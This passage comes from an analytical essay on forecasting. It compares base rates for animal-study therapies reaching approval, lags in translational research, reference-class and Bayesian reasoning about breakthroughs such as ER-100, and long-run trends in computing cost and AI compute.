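- 27 without approval, either still experimental or, like some supplements, with no route to it.

The paper presents 3 out of 83, or 3.6 percent, as the true success rate of new treatments tested in animals. But all 83 drugs came from studies that had already progressed to human trials, so 3.6 percent is the approval rate only for drugs that got that far. The rate for all treatments first tested in rodents must be lower, unless the search missed many approved drugs. Nobody can calculate that rate from the published totals, because 1,257 is the number of studies and 83 is the number of drugs.

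The denominator also has a fault that has the opposite effect. The 29 drugs approved for something else include statins and the transplant drug ciclosporin, which could hardly qualify as new drugs for an injury. Without those 29, the share is 3 out of 54, or 5.6 percent. If they are kept and the four complicated approvals count as successes, it is 7 out of 83, or 8.4 percent. The nearest equivalent in Ineichen and colleagues' data is 14 approvals among 165 therapies that had reached a human study, or 8.5 percent. The match is partly luck, since the definitions differ, but the two papers' results are closer than their main figures suggest.

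A treatment could still fail in patients after many encouraging animal studies. Six of the twelve studies of progesterone for brain injury counted as having progressed to trials, one of the highest shares for any treatment. Progesterone then showed no benefit in two large trials, with 882 and 1,195 patients.

BMP2, the second protein in Yu and colleagues' digit experiment, was one of the three clear successes. Surgeons use it to fuse bones in the lower spine. In 2008 the FDA warned of life-threatening complications when surgeons used it in the neck, a use the agency had not approved. Entwistle and colleagues found major safety concerns after approval for six of the seven successful drugs. However, they added this analysis after writing their protocol, and their criteria were broad enough to include expensive lawsuits. A regenerative treatment that uses BMP2 would start with an advantage because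 doctors already know a good deal about the protein, including some of its harms.

The paper lists its authors' affiliations as the Pebble Institute and Pebble Biotechnology Laboratories, both in Manchester. It argues that anyone proposing more small-rodent studies of acute injury should now have to justify them. It also reports the rate under several definitions, with results ranging from 1.2 to 20.0 percent, so readers who distrust the strictest definition can use another.

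### Laboratory promises from 1979 to 1983

Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues studied older and more prominent results in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). They selected 101 articles published between 1979 and 1983 in six major basic science journals. They chose only articles that clearly stated that the finding promised a new treatment or means of prevention, so this set is probably the closest match to the "miracle mouse".

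John Ioannidis, who worked on the study, reported in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* that by 2003, 27 of the technologies had been tested in a published randomised trial and 19 had at least one positive trial. Five were licensed for clinical use, and one was in wide use. Ioannidis and his colleagues repeated the last two numbers in a 2008 article in *Science*, as quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research*. Later accounts of the trial figure vary a little. Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, reports that 25 percent reached a clinical trial after twenty years.

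The 2003 study's five licences out of 101 are close to the 5 percent reported by Ineichen and colleagues. This is reassuring, but the comparison is loose because the 2003 study started with claims in basic science, which need not have involved an animal, and counted licences at least twenty years later.

Money seems to have affected which findings reached human experiments. Findings with an author from industry were about ten times as likely to reach them, and those with industry support were three times as likely. Companies may have recognised the better ideas, but some of the other findings may have stalled because nobody paid for the next step.

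### Ten, seventeen and twenty-four years

People who write about medical research often say that a discovery takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, traced the figure to three sources that had measured different things. Balas and Boren added up the times from separate studies, each covering one stage between original research and use in practice. Grant and colleagues followed citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborn babies, a span that ranged from 13 years for artificial surfactant (a substance that helps immature lungs stay open) to 21 years for feeding through a vein. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit of the time from discovering a drug to selling it.

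Morris and colleagues suspected that the agreement was partly an artefact. Citation indexes, other records and people's memories go back only so far, so studies tend to miss the longest lags, and this may limit different studies to a similar maximum. Morris and colleagues also found that Balas and Boren had used a single value for one stage that took anywhere from 6 to 13 years. Correcting for this changed the estimate from 17 years to a range of 17 to 23 years.

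The 2008 article in *Science* found a longer gap. According to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post from that month, the team assembled a pool of important medical interventions, then worked backwards from articles with more than 1,000 citations to the first description of each intervention. The median gap was 24 years. Because the team started with famous interventions, their method cannot show how often a discovery succeeds.

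| Lag | Clock starts | Clock stops | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | First published animal study | Approval | Median for therapies that won approval |
| 17 years (Balas and Boren) | Original research | Use in practice | Sum of separate stages |
| 17 years (Grant) | Oldest of four generations of papers | Most recent paper | Typical of five advances in newborn care |
| 17 years (Wratschko) | Discovery of a drug | Sale | Upper limit |
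| 24 years | First description | First highly cited article | Median for famous interventions |

All three numbers could describe the same treatment. Suppose a chemist describes a compound in 1990 and a laboratory first tests it on sick mice in 2000. A regulator approves it in 2010, ten years after the mouse test. A famous trial appears in 2014, 24 years after the chemist's description, and by 2017, 17 years after the mouse test, most doctors use the treatment. A 24-year lag in one source and a 10-year lag in another therefore don't show that medicine has sped up, because the two lags start and end at different events.

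In *How long does biomedical research take*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) proposed eleven events that researchers can usually date, such as the first patient recruited, the filing of a patent and approval, so that different studies could time the same stretch of research. Earlier studies that had timed roughly the same stretch showed little change over the years. The time from the start of human testing to US approval was 8.2 years in a study from 1991 and 7.5 years in one from 2003. Hanney and colleagues also report that the time between the first and last phases of clinical trials has changed little.

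### Therapies that are still waiting

The ten-year median from animal study to approval is based only on the few therapies that won approval. The lower limit of its statistical uncertainty is four years, and Ineichen and colleagues could not estimate an upper limit. They also tried a method that includes the therapies still waiting, but too few had been approved to give a median, which is the time by which half are approved. A patient who hears about a cure in mice and expects it in ten years has therefore misread the figure, because most such cures had not been approved.

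The same omission can make translation appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose that therapies take 5, 10, 15 or 20 years to go from first test to approval, each equally often, and that someone checks the records in 2023. All the therapies first tested in 1995 have been approved, with an average lag of 12.5 years. Of those first tested in 2010, only the ones that take 5 or 10 years have been approved, so the average lag appears 40 percent shorter, at 7.5 years. A fair comparison gives every group the same period and counts how many therapies are approved within it. In this example, half of each group is approved within ten years.

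Reviewers also choose which therapies to review. Ineichen and colleagues consider this their most important limitation, since people may review translation more often in fields where something has already reached patients, which would make the percentages too high. Journals add to the problem by publishing encouraging animal results more readily than dull ones. But a field can also attract reviewers because it keeps failing, as stroke research has, which would make the percentages too low. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so 5 percent is better read as "a small minority" than as a precise probability.

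### Whether the mouse is to blame

A therapy can fail in people for many reasons besides the differences between mice and humans. Ineichen and colleagues describe several cases in which the experiment did not resemble the illness. Laboratories tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other diseases. Animals received drugs about nine and a half minutes after cardiac arrest, while people received them after about nineteen. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that weak design in both animal studies and early human studies explains most of the gap between early promise and approval.

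Researchers may also have chosen poorly which treatments to test in patients. Ioannidis cites a study of 1,026 treatments tried against stroke in animals. Those that went on to human testing had reduced the damage in animals by about as much as those that did not. If researchers were not picking the best candidates, the failures in patients are only weak evidence of how well the best animal results could have predicted human ones.

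Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, accepts that treatments also fail for lack of money, a workable manufacturing process or a good trial. He still wants to replace animal experiments with methods such as laboratory-grown human tissue, and he uses evidence that does not depend on whether treatments are approved. When researchers make animal experiments more rigorous, the benefits they measure tend to shrink. Sueur takes this to mean that the problem is more fundamental than careless work. But smaller benefits in animals would be closer to the disappointing results in people, so the finding also fits the view that careful animal experiments predict better. His other argument, that selective publication inflates the 86 percent agreement, is stronger.

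Sueur sorted 86 works that cite Ineichen and colleagues by their attitude to animal research. Ten defended it, twelve criticised it, and most of the rest either promoted other methods or took no side. He did the sorting alone and is a party to the dispute, but he presents the defence fairly. Defenders argue that cells in a dish do not reproduce an immune system, a psychiatric illness or the failure of several organs at once, and that alternatives are not yet ready for every purpose. They want better animal studies, used alongside human methods.

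A low approval rate is a weak argument against animal research unless there is another rate to compare it with. Ineichen and colleagues suggest looking at medical devices, which companies develop largely without animals and which may do no better. Animal tests also stop some harmful compounds before people take them, and these compounds are left out of studies that begin with promising results. Some benefits are slower and less direct. In *The Translational Value of Preclinical Research*, a group that studies the retina recalls manipulating biological pathways in animals simply to learn how they worked, long before the research had a medical purpose.

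If the causes of earlier failures persist, whether they were biology, bad trials or missing money makes little difference to an estimate of when a mouse result will help patients. But the causes matter a great deal for whether the success rate can change. Better experiments and better choices of what to test could raise it without any new discovery about mice.

### Results that predate today's AI

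None of these studies can show how current AI affects the odds that an animal result reaches patients. The laboratory promises date from 1979 to 1983 and the rodent injury studies from 1990 to 2010. Ineichen and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2023, so the 281 therapies in their main result had all entered animal testing by about 2013. People who expect AI to find better drugs can reasonably object that the base rate comes from an earlier period.

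Entwistle and colleagues argue that the older habits persist. They cite a Danish comparison in which the share of animal studies that reported assigning animals at random rose from 24 percent in 2009 to 41 percent in 2018, so most still did not report it. They also put the chance of approval for a drug entering clinical trials at about 10 to 14 percent, unchanged from earlier benchmarks. These findings give reason to doubt that the rate had improved much before today's AI, but they don't show how well drugs designed with AI's help will do.

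If AI picks better candidates, the first sign should be a larger share of therapies succeeding in trials. The lag between animal results and patient use could stay about the same, because doctors still have to recruit patients and wait for the results. The ten-year result for a therapy first tested in animals in 2025 will be available in 2035.

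## How far one breakthrough should move the estimate

After reading about the "miracle mouse" in 2005, the blogger jwbats concluded that people would soon regrow lost limbs and that progress in general was accelerating. These conclusions need different evidence, because a treatment can go from mice to patients during decades of steady progress, and it can fail even if progress is accelerating.

### Starting from similar cases

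Forecasters have a method for estimating whether a single project will succeed, which goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and begins by ignoring most of what is exciting about the project. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) describes a publisher who wants to know how well a novel will sell. The publisher knows about this novel, such as its author and plot, and about novels in general, such as how many copies they usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on the details of the case, even when these are scanty and unreliable, and neglect how such cases usually turn out.

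*On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4* proposed that people judge an outcome likely when it resembles their impression of the case. A mouse regrowing a toe closely resembles a person regrowing a finger, so it is easy to predict the second from the first. But the resemblance doesn't show how often treatments fail between mice and people.

People overlook the same thing when they plan. Builders finish on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather stays normal. Each problem is unlikely, but there is a good chance of at least one. Similarly, a therapy that works in mice must clear several hurdles before it reaches patients. If there are five hurdles and it has a 60 percent chance at each (invented figures), its chance of clearing all five is about 8 percent, even though it will probably clear the next one.

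In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, retells a story of Kahneman's. Kahneman was on a team developing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that they needed 18 to 30 months to finish. Someone then asked the team's expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and he saw no reason to think that this team was better. He had known this record all along but had not applied it to his own project. The team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

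Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for applying this lesson. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, checks how much their results varied, and places the new project within that range. Flyvbjerg's class for British roads had 172 finished projects, and four fifths of them overran their budgets by no more than 32 percent. A planner who wants an 80 percent chance of staying within budget therefore adds 32 percent to the estimate. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) includes a last step, in which the forecaster compares the project with its class and adjusts the result.

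Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula for the size of the adjustment. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and the editor can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so they convert the 80 percent into an accuracy score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The forecast then moves 60 percent of the way from the average to the hunch:

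4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

An editor who could do no better than chance should forecast 4,000 for every book, however good it seemed. The size of the adjustment depends on how well such impressions have predicted results before, not on how strongly they are felt.

In medicine, scientists' enthusiasm for a result does not seem to strongly predict whether it will lead to randomised trials. Leenaars and colleagues report that about a third of the highly cited animal experiments in a study by Hackam and a colleague did so. Among the therapies that Ineichen and colleagues followed for more than ten years, the share was 40 percent. The samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but the highly cited experiments show no obvious advantage.

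### What justifies a higher estimate

Under Flyvbjerg's rule, planners may add less to a cost estimate than the reference class suggests only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the people behind the earlier projects. The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh had added 25 percent to a base cost of £255 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, which reviewed the plan, added 57 percent, based on the record of rail projects, and arrived at £400 million. Strong evidence of better risk control could have justified adding less, but Arup thought the case for doing so was weak.

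The equivalent rule for a therapy is to raise the estimate only for a feature that most of the class lacked and that made success more likely in earlier cases. Independent replication is an obvious candidate. In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (2018), Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues ran simulations based on 440 animal studies of stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. Single-laboratory studies generally misjudged the size of an effect, and larger samples made their estimates even less accurate, presumably because they measured the peculiarities of one laboratory more precisely. Using two to four laboratories without adding animals raised, by up to 42 percentage points, the share of studies whose margin of error contained the true effect. Results from real experiments are consistent with the simulations. *A systematic assessment of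 preclinical multilaboratory studies and a comparison to single laboratory studies* covers sixteen multi-laboratory studies, which found significantly smaller effects than matched single-laboratory studies.

Even so, an effect that every mouse laboratory can reproduce may be absent in people, because replication removes only one reason for failure. Huang, Pawel and colleagues, in *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, stress that statistical tests of replication often assume that both studies measure the same effect, which is unlikely when the species differ.

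The benefit of human genetics has been measured better. If people who carry a certain variant of a gene get a disease more often, the gene may well help to cause the disease, and a drug that acts on it has a better chance of working. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) compared a database of drug programmes with the known links between genes and diseases, and found that drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first phase of human trials to the market. In *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, King, Davis and Degner (2019) had found a more than twofold gain where the responsible gene was clear. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials win approval, so genetic support raises the chance to roughly a quarter, and about three in four of these drugs still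 fail.

The 2.6 figure covers only the stages from human trials onwards. Researchers also discovered most of the genetic links after the drug programmes had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that the benefit of choosing targets by genetics in advance remains unclear. King and colleagues found that the advantage held in later approvals, but only for links from single-gene disorders. Drug development can also be slow even with a genetic link. Minikel and colleagues report that, for programmes with genetic support from the start, approval came on average 21 years after the link was discovered.

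Results from patients don't depend on animals and people responding alike, and their responses can differ greatly. Ineichen and colleagues describe a cancer-killing virus with tumour regression rates of 80 to 100 percent in animals but 0 to 24 percent in people. They also cite a review of 37 stroke treatments whose benefits were smaller in early human trials than in animals, and smaller still in large trials. Promising results from small early trials should therefore be discounted too.

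A delivery method that doctors already use successfully also helps, because getting a treatment into the right cells is often a separate problem. But these features overlap, so multiplying the estimate by a separate bonus for each would exaggerate their effect. A forecaster who starts from the success rate of therapies in human trials would also count a feature twice by adding a bonus for permission to start the trial, because every therapy in that group had permission.

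### The 2005 mice and ER-100

| Feature | MRL mice in 2005 | ER-100 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Good for ear holes, contradictory for the heart, none for toes | A second mouse study, with monkey data apparently unpublished |
| Human genetics | No responsible gene identified, even in mice | Little, because the treatment adds embryonic genes and does not target a known disease gene |
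| Results in patients | None | First patient treated, no results at that point |
| Proven delivery | No treatment to deliver | Same type of virus already successful in an inherited eye disease |

In 2005 the MRL mice were a promising laboratory finding, and about 5 percent of such findings led to a licensed treatment within about twenty years. The regrown hearts and toes didn't justify an estimate above 5 percent for the mice. A lower one would have been reasonable, since their ability was unusual and nobody knew how to turn it into a drug.

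The estimate for ER-100, which uses three genes to rejuvenate nerve cells in the eye, starts at around 10 percent because the treatment has reached human trials. The best reason to raise it is that a virus delivers the genes, and *New strategies for neuro protection in glaucoma* notes that the same type of virus has already succeeded in replacing faulty genes in inherited retinal disease. *Organ‐Specific Dedifferentiation and Epigenetic Remodeling in In Vivo Reprogramming* also describes mice in which the three genes stayed on for over 20 months without causing detectable tumours.

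There are also reasons for caution. In *FDA OKs risky, pioneering OSK rejuvenation trial with Sinclair's ER-100*, a stem-cell biologist writes that the monkey results appear to be unpublished and that tumours in a patient's eye would be catastrophic. The post quotes another specialist, Jeanne Loring, who warns that such genetic switches never turn off completely. Life Biosciences, the company running the trial, told Scientific American (*World-first*) that it had seen no serious adverse effects in rodents or monkeys. The trial will initially treat at most 12 people with glaucoma, and according to the company's trial record, its goal is to test the safety and tolerability of a single dose.

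An estimate of 10 to 20 percent for eventual approval seems defensible. A range is better than a single figure because the closest reference class, partial reprogramming in people, has no finished cases. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (2010), the philosopher Isaac Levi allows some probabilities to remain indeterminate. He also distinguishes evidence that requires people to adopt a base rate as their own probability from evidence that only permits it.

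ER-100 took about five and a half years to go from mouse paper to first patient, which is close to the median, so its speed is no reason to raise the estimate.

### Headlines as evidence of acceleration

A headline is evidence of acceleration only if it is more likely to appear when progress is accelerating than when it isn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule uses this ratio to update a belief:

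odds after = odds before × P(evidence if accelerating) / P(evidence if not)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that progress is accelerating, and then a startling result in mice makes the news. If the chance of such a story in any given year is 99 percent when progress is accelerating and 95 percent when it is not, the story is only 1.04 times as likely under acceleration. The person's estimate therefore rises to just 10.4 percent.

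If we imagine 1,000 possible worlds, 100 with acceleration and 900 without, the headline appears in 99 of the accelerating worlds and 855 of the others. That makes 954 worlds with the headline, of which 99, or 10.4 percent, are accelerating.

Now suppose that the typical time from first animal test to approval halves, in a fair count that includes the therapies still waiting. This could happen without general acceleration, for instance because regulators dropped a requirement, but it would be surprising. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, the ratio is 10 and the same 10 percent belief rises to 53 percent. All the probabilities in this table are illustrative:

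| Evidence | Probability if accelerating | Probability if not | A 10% belief becomes, if it appears | A 10% belief becomes, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startling mouse headline within a year | 0.99 | 0.95 | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Approval lag halves | 0.50 | 0.05 | 53% | 5.5% |

We would learn much more from a year without a breakthrough headline than from a year with one, because almost everyone expects one. Believers may think 0.95 is too high a probability for such a headline under steady progress. If steady progress produced one only every other year, the estimated probability that a singularity is near would rise to 18 percent, which is higher than before but still far from proof.

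A long run of headlines should not move the estimate much either. Ten years in a row with at least one startling mouse story would raise the estimate to about 14 percent if the years were independent. On the original figures, it would take 54 such years to get past 50 percent.

### More headlines at the same success rate

A growing number of headlines is better evidence than a single story, but the number also depends on how much research people do. If 1,000 experiments produce 20 striking results, 2,000 will produce about 40 at the same 2 percent success rate. Some of the extra results may help patients, but the average experiment is no more productive. If research effort doubles every decade, the number of headlines will also double, which is ordinary exponential growth.

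Testing more therapies makes at least one approval more likely, even if each therapy's chance of working stays the same. If 20 independent therapies each have a 5 percent chance of approval, the probability that all of them fail is 0.95^20, or 36 percent, so the chance of at least one approval is 64 percent. With 40 therapies, it is 87 percent. Anyone who hears only about an approved therapy will find its history convincing, because it passed every test.

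Luck can produce successes in the same way. Suppose 20 laboratories test a useless treatment, and each has a 5 percent chance of a positive result by accident. The chance that at least one gets a positive result is again 64 percent. If only the laboratories with positive results publish, readers won't see the failures.

Selection also makes real effects look larger than they are. Huang and colleagues found this in simulations where only strongly positive animal results led to human trials. A treatment with a modest benefit may need some luck to look impressive enough to be selected, and that luck is unlikely to happen again in patients.

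Failures missing from the record do not all bias estimates in the same direction, however. *Six decades of evidence* observes that when companies abandon a compound before testing it in people, nobody learns how it would have done. Some of those compounds might have worked. Public trial registers fill part of the gap, at least for the later stages. ER-100 is listed in one, so a failed trial would leave a public record, which failed mouse experiments usually don't.

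The likelihood ratio therefore depends on the probability that at least one startling story would reach the reader. The MRL mouse may have been very improbable, but newspapers had thousands of experiments to choose from that year and could have found a startling story in another one.

### When the past is a poor guide

People who expect a singularity can fairly reply that base rates come from the past, so a forecaster who always relies on them will miss a break from it. Flyvbjerg concedes that his method may fail to predict unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky go further and call some forecasts essentially unique, with little or no general record to draw on, such as the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia.

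Their answer to the objection was that a forecaster who tries to spot exceptions will catch a few, but only by wrongly expecting many others. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 exciting discoveries will transform medicine, and that an expert recognises 8 of those 10 but also wrongly picks a tenth of the rest. The expert then predicts 107 revolutions, of which 8 happen. This is a reason to keep the probability low, but not to ignore the possibility. Someone with a lot to lose from a real break can prepare for it while still putting its probability at 5 percent.

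The reply is strongest for platform technologies, in which one method serves many treatments. With viral delivery, for example, developers can keep the virus and change the genes it carries. Life Biosciences is already studying its approach in animals with liver disease. If a platform removes a common cause of failure, the old base rate of success is too low for every therapy that uses it.

How much a breakthrough could raise the success rate of drugs in trials depends on which failures it prevents. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* attributes about half of drug failures to lack of efficacy and a quarter to lack of safety. Suppose 10 of every 100 drugs that enter trials succeed. Preventing every safety failure could rescue at most about 22 of the other 90, raising the success rate to roughly a third. Preventing every efficacy failure could rescue at most 45,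 raising it to 55 percent. Either would be a revolution in medicine, but better drug delivery alone would probably achieve much less.

A platform's treatments can also fail together. The 64 percent chance of at least one approval assumed that the 20 therapies would succeed or fail independently. If all 20 relied on partial reprogramming and the method turned out to cause tumours, they might all fail. Pete Williams, a neurobiologist in Melbourne, raised a similar concern when he told Scientific American that if the ER-100 trial went catastrophically wrong, "it might screw us all in the future."

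Believers could show that a platform had changed the odds without waiting decades. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that it has raised the approval rate from 10 to 40 percent. If exactly four of its first ten therapies win approval, that result is about 22 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, and the sceptic should raise the 10 percent estimate to 71 percent. The ten have to be the first to enter trials, including any that fail. Knowing which cause of failure the platform removes would also help rule out the possibility that the successes came from a run of easy diseases.

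The reply succeeds once results like these exist. Until then, a plausible mechanism like ER-100's justifies widening the range and raising the estimate somewhat, but the old base rate remains the best starting point.

Even a proven platform would not by itself show that overall progress is accelerating. Raising the approval rate from 10 to 40 percent quadruples the number of successful drugs once, and the rate cannot exceed 100 percent.

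## Long series on computing: speed, cost and the effort behind them

Unlike single breakthroughs, computing has many results that can be compared on one scale, spanning more than a century. This record is the best evidence for Kurzweil's side.

### Moore's law and the cost of a calculation

Moore's law describes how many transistors, the tiny switches that do a computer's work, manufacturers can fit on a chip. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number had doubled every year since the first integrated circuits. Ten years later he lowered the rate, and the usual version today has the number doubling about every two years. The number of transistors alone doesn't determine a computer's speed or price. How much calculation a dollar buys also depends on how fast the transistors run, how engineers arrange them and what the machine costs.

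In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimated the cost of computing directly. He used data on 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and compared them with a person using pencil and paper. He defined one unit of computing power as the ability to add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in eighty. By 2006, machines were about two trillion times that fast, and the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion.

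Almost all of this happened after 1940. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in the country, winning four events out of five. Nordhaus fitted a separate trend to each decade after 1945, and his rates convert into these halving times:

| Period | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No statistically clear fall |
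| 1945–1955 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months |

This is acceleration in the strict sense, because the growth rate itself rose. It began long before Moore's law, which supports Kurzweil's view that the trend does not depend on any one technology. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that long-run studies of computing suggest faster-than-exponential improvement, and that a simple exponential may be a fair approximation only over fifty years or less.

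But the rate rose in two jumps, in the 1940s and the mid-1980s, rather than steadily, as Kurzweil's law implies. Between the jumps, progress slowed for forty years and the halving time more than doubled. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

Comparing an adding machine with a modern computer means linking different tests together, so errors could build up. Nordhaus checked for this by having a personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation, against 410 billion in his index, which is very close for such a long chain of tests. The choice of what to price matters more. From 1990 to 2004, the official US price index for personal computers took about two and a half years to halve each time, while Nordhaus's cost of computing took a little over one. Buyers also pay for disk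 drives, software and a box, which don't get cheaper as quickly as calculation does.

### Slower gains since the 1990s

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the cost series to more recent years and accounted for cloud computing (renting machines over the internet) and new types of chip. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

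The chips that companies buy for AI have improved at a similar pace. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, updated on 5 November 2026, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, after inflation, doubling about every 21 months. But computing power per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

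Blackwell also shows how transistor counts can keep growing while chips get harder to shrink. Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 has 80 billion transistors and its Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion, an increase well above the pace of Moore's law. Nvidia reached that number by joining two large pieces of silicon, each with about 30 percent more transistors than an H100. Both chips were made with closely related manufacturing processes, so the 30 percent gain probably understates what the industry could do. Joining two pieces gives a more powerful product, but the manufacturer has to make both.

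Compared with Nordhaus's figures, the recent doubling times appear to show a slowdown: 11 months from 1985 to 1995, 14 months from 1995 to 2006, 16 months since 2005 by Kurzweil's own account, and 21 months for AI chips since 2023. The series cover different machines, so the exact sequence is weak evidence, but it does not support the claim that doubling times are shrinking.

### Trends as forecasts

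A straight line through old data may not predict the future well. Researchers test such lines by hindcasting, in which they fit a formula to the data available at an earlier date and compare its forecast with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this with six formulas and the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy and computer hardware. Two formulas matter most here. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time, whatever anyone does. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls with the total number of units ever made:

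Moore: cost = B · exp(−mt)

Wright: cost = B · x^(−w), where x is cumulative production

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The 2017 follow-up *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The difference is small because cumulative production tends to grow exponentially. If it grows at rate g, Wright's law with exponent w becomes Moore's law with rate m = wg, and the two fit the data equally well.

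Moore's law and Wright's law would give different predictions if production growth slowed. Suppose the cost of a chip halves every two years while cumulative production doubles every year. If cumulative production later takes two years to double, Moore's law still predicts that cost will halve every two years, but Wright's law predicts that it will halve every four. Kurzweil's extrapolations are therefore safer while the industry is booming, as it is now, than they would be after the boom.

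Nagy and colleagues also found that computing improves unusually fast but follows the same kind of curve as the other technologies they studied. Even the cost of producing beer has fallen roughly exponentially. This supports Kurzweil's claim that exponential progress is real and persistent, but such progress is too common to be strong evidence that a singularity is near.

### An error band for transistor prices

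Farmer and Lafond asked how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. A good or bad year permanently moves the starting point for the next one, so errors accumulate. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead has a standard deviation of

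K · √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term from not knowing the true average rate.

For transistors, Farmer and Lafond had 38 years of prices, with μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24. The central forecast for ten years is a fall by a factor of e^5, or about 150. The standard deviation is 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or 0.86. In real data, however, a good year tends to follow a good year, and the correction that best matched past forecast errors raises this to 1.15. Two standard deviations either way, which cover about 95 percent of outcomes, then mean multiplying or dividing the forecast by 10:

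| Years ahead | Central forecast of the fall in price | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 times | 1.0 to 2.7 times |
| 10 | 150 times | 15 to 1,500 times |
| 20 | 22,000 times | 600 to 800,000 times |

The direction of the trend is close to certain, but it is much harder to predict how far prices will have fallen after twenty years. This uncertainty makes it hard to read a date like 2045 off a chart, and also hard to detect acceleration. At the top of the ten-year range, the price halves about every 11 months, compared with 17 months on average, and a decade that fast can occur by chance in a model whose underlying rate never changes. For the same reason, the jumps in Nordhaus's series may be less statistically secure than they look, though the break in the 1940s is too large for chance to explain well.

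Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 test forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies. If technologies generally accelerated, these forecasts should have been too pessimistic. Instead, at horizons beyond about eleven years, progress was a little slower than predicted. The sample was also biased toward improving technologies, because they had already excluded 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity.

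### AI computing and who pays for it

The fastest-growing current series track the machines that train AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled data on about 500 of these machines. They fitted trends to the 57 that began operating between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked in the world's top ten at the time. The performance of these leading machines grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. Both the number of chips per machine and the performance of each chip grew 1.6 times a year.

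Performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, while hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 and power use by a factor of 2.0. Each year, a dollar therefore bought only about 1.3 times as much performance as the year before (2.5 divided by 1.9). If budgets had stayed constant, performance would have doubled about every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and it records the speed that manufacturers advertise, not the speed that users achieve. The growth rate also depends on which machines are compared. Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, held the record in March 2025 and was just over 50 times as fast as the record holder of 2019, which means that the top speed grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year. The rate is this low because some machines from 2017 and 2018 were well above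 the later trend.

The computation used to train leading language models has grown faster still, by 5 times a year since 2020 (range 4 to 6), according to Epoch AI's dashboard. Developers used more and better chips and trained for longer. The length of training runs grew about 1.4 times a year, which Epoch AI estimates contributed about a third of the growth in computation since 2018. This lengthening can't continue for much longer, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. The cost of training has risen 3.5 times a year, so here too most of the growth comes from bigger budgets.

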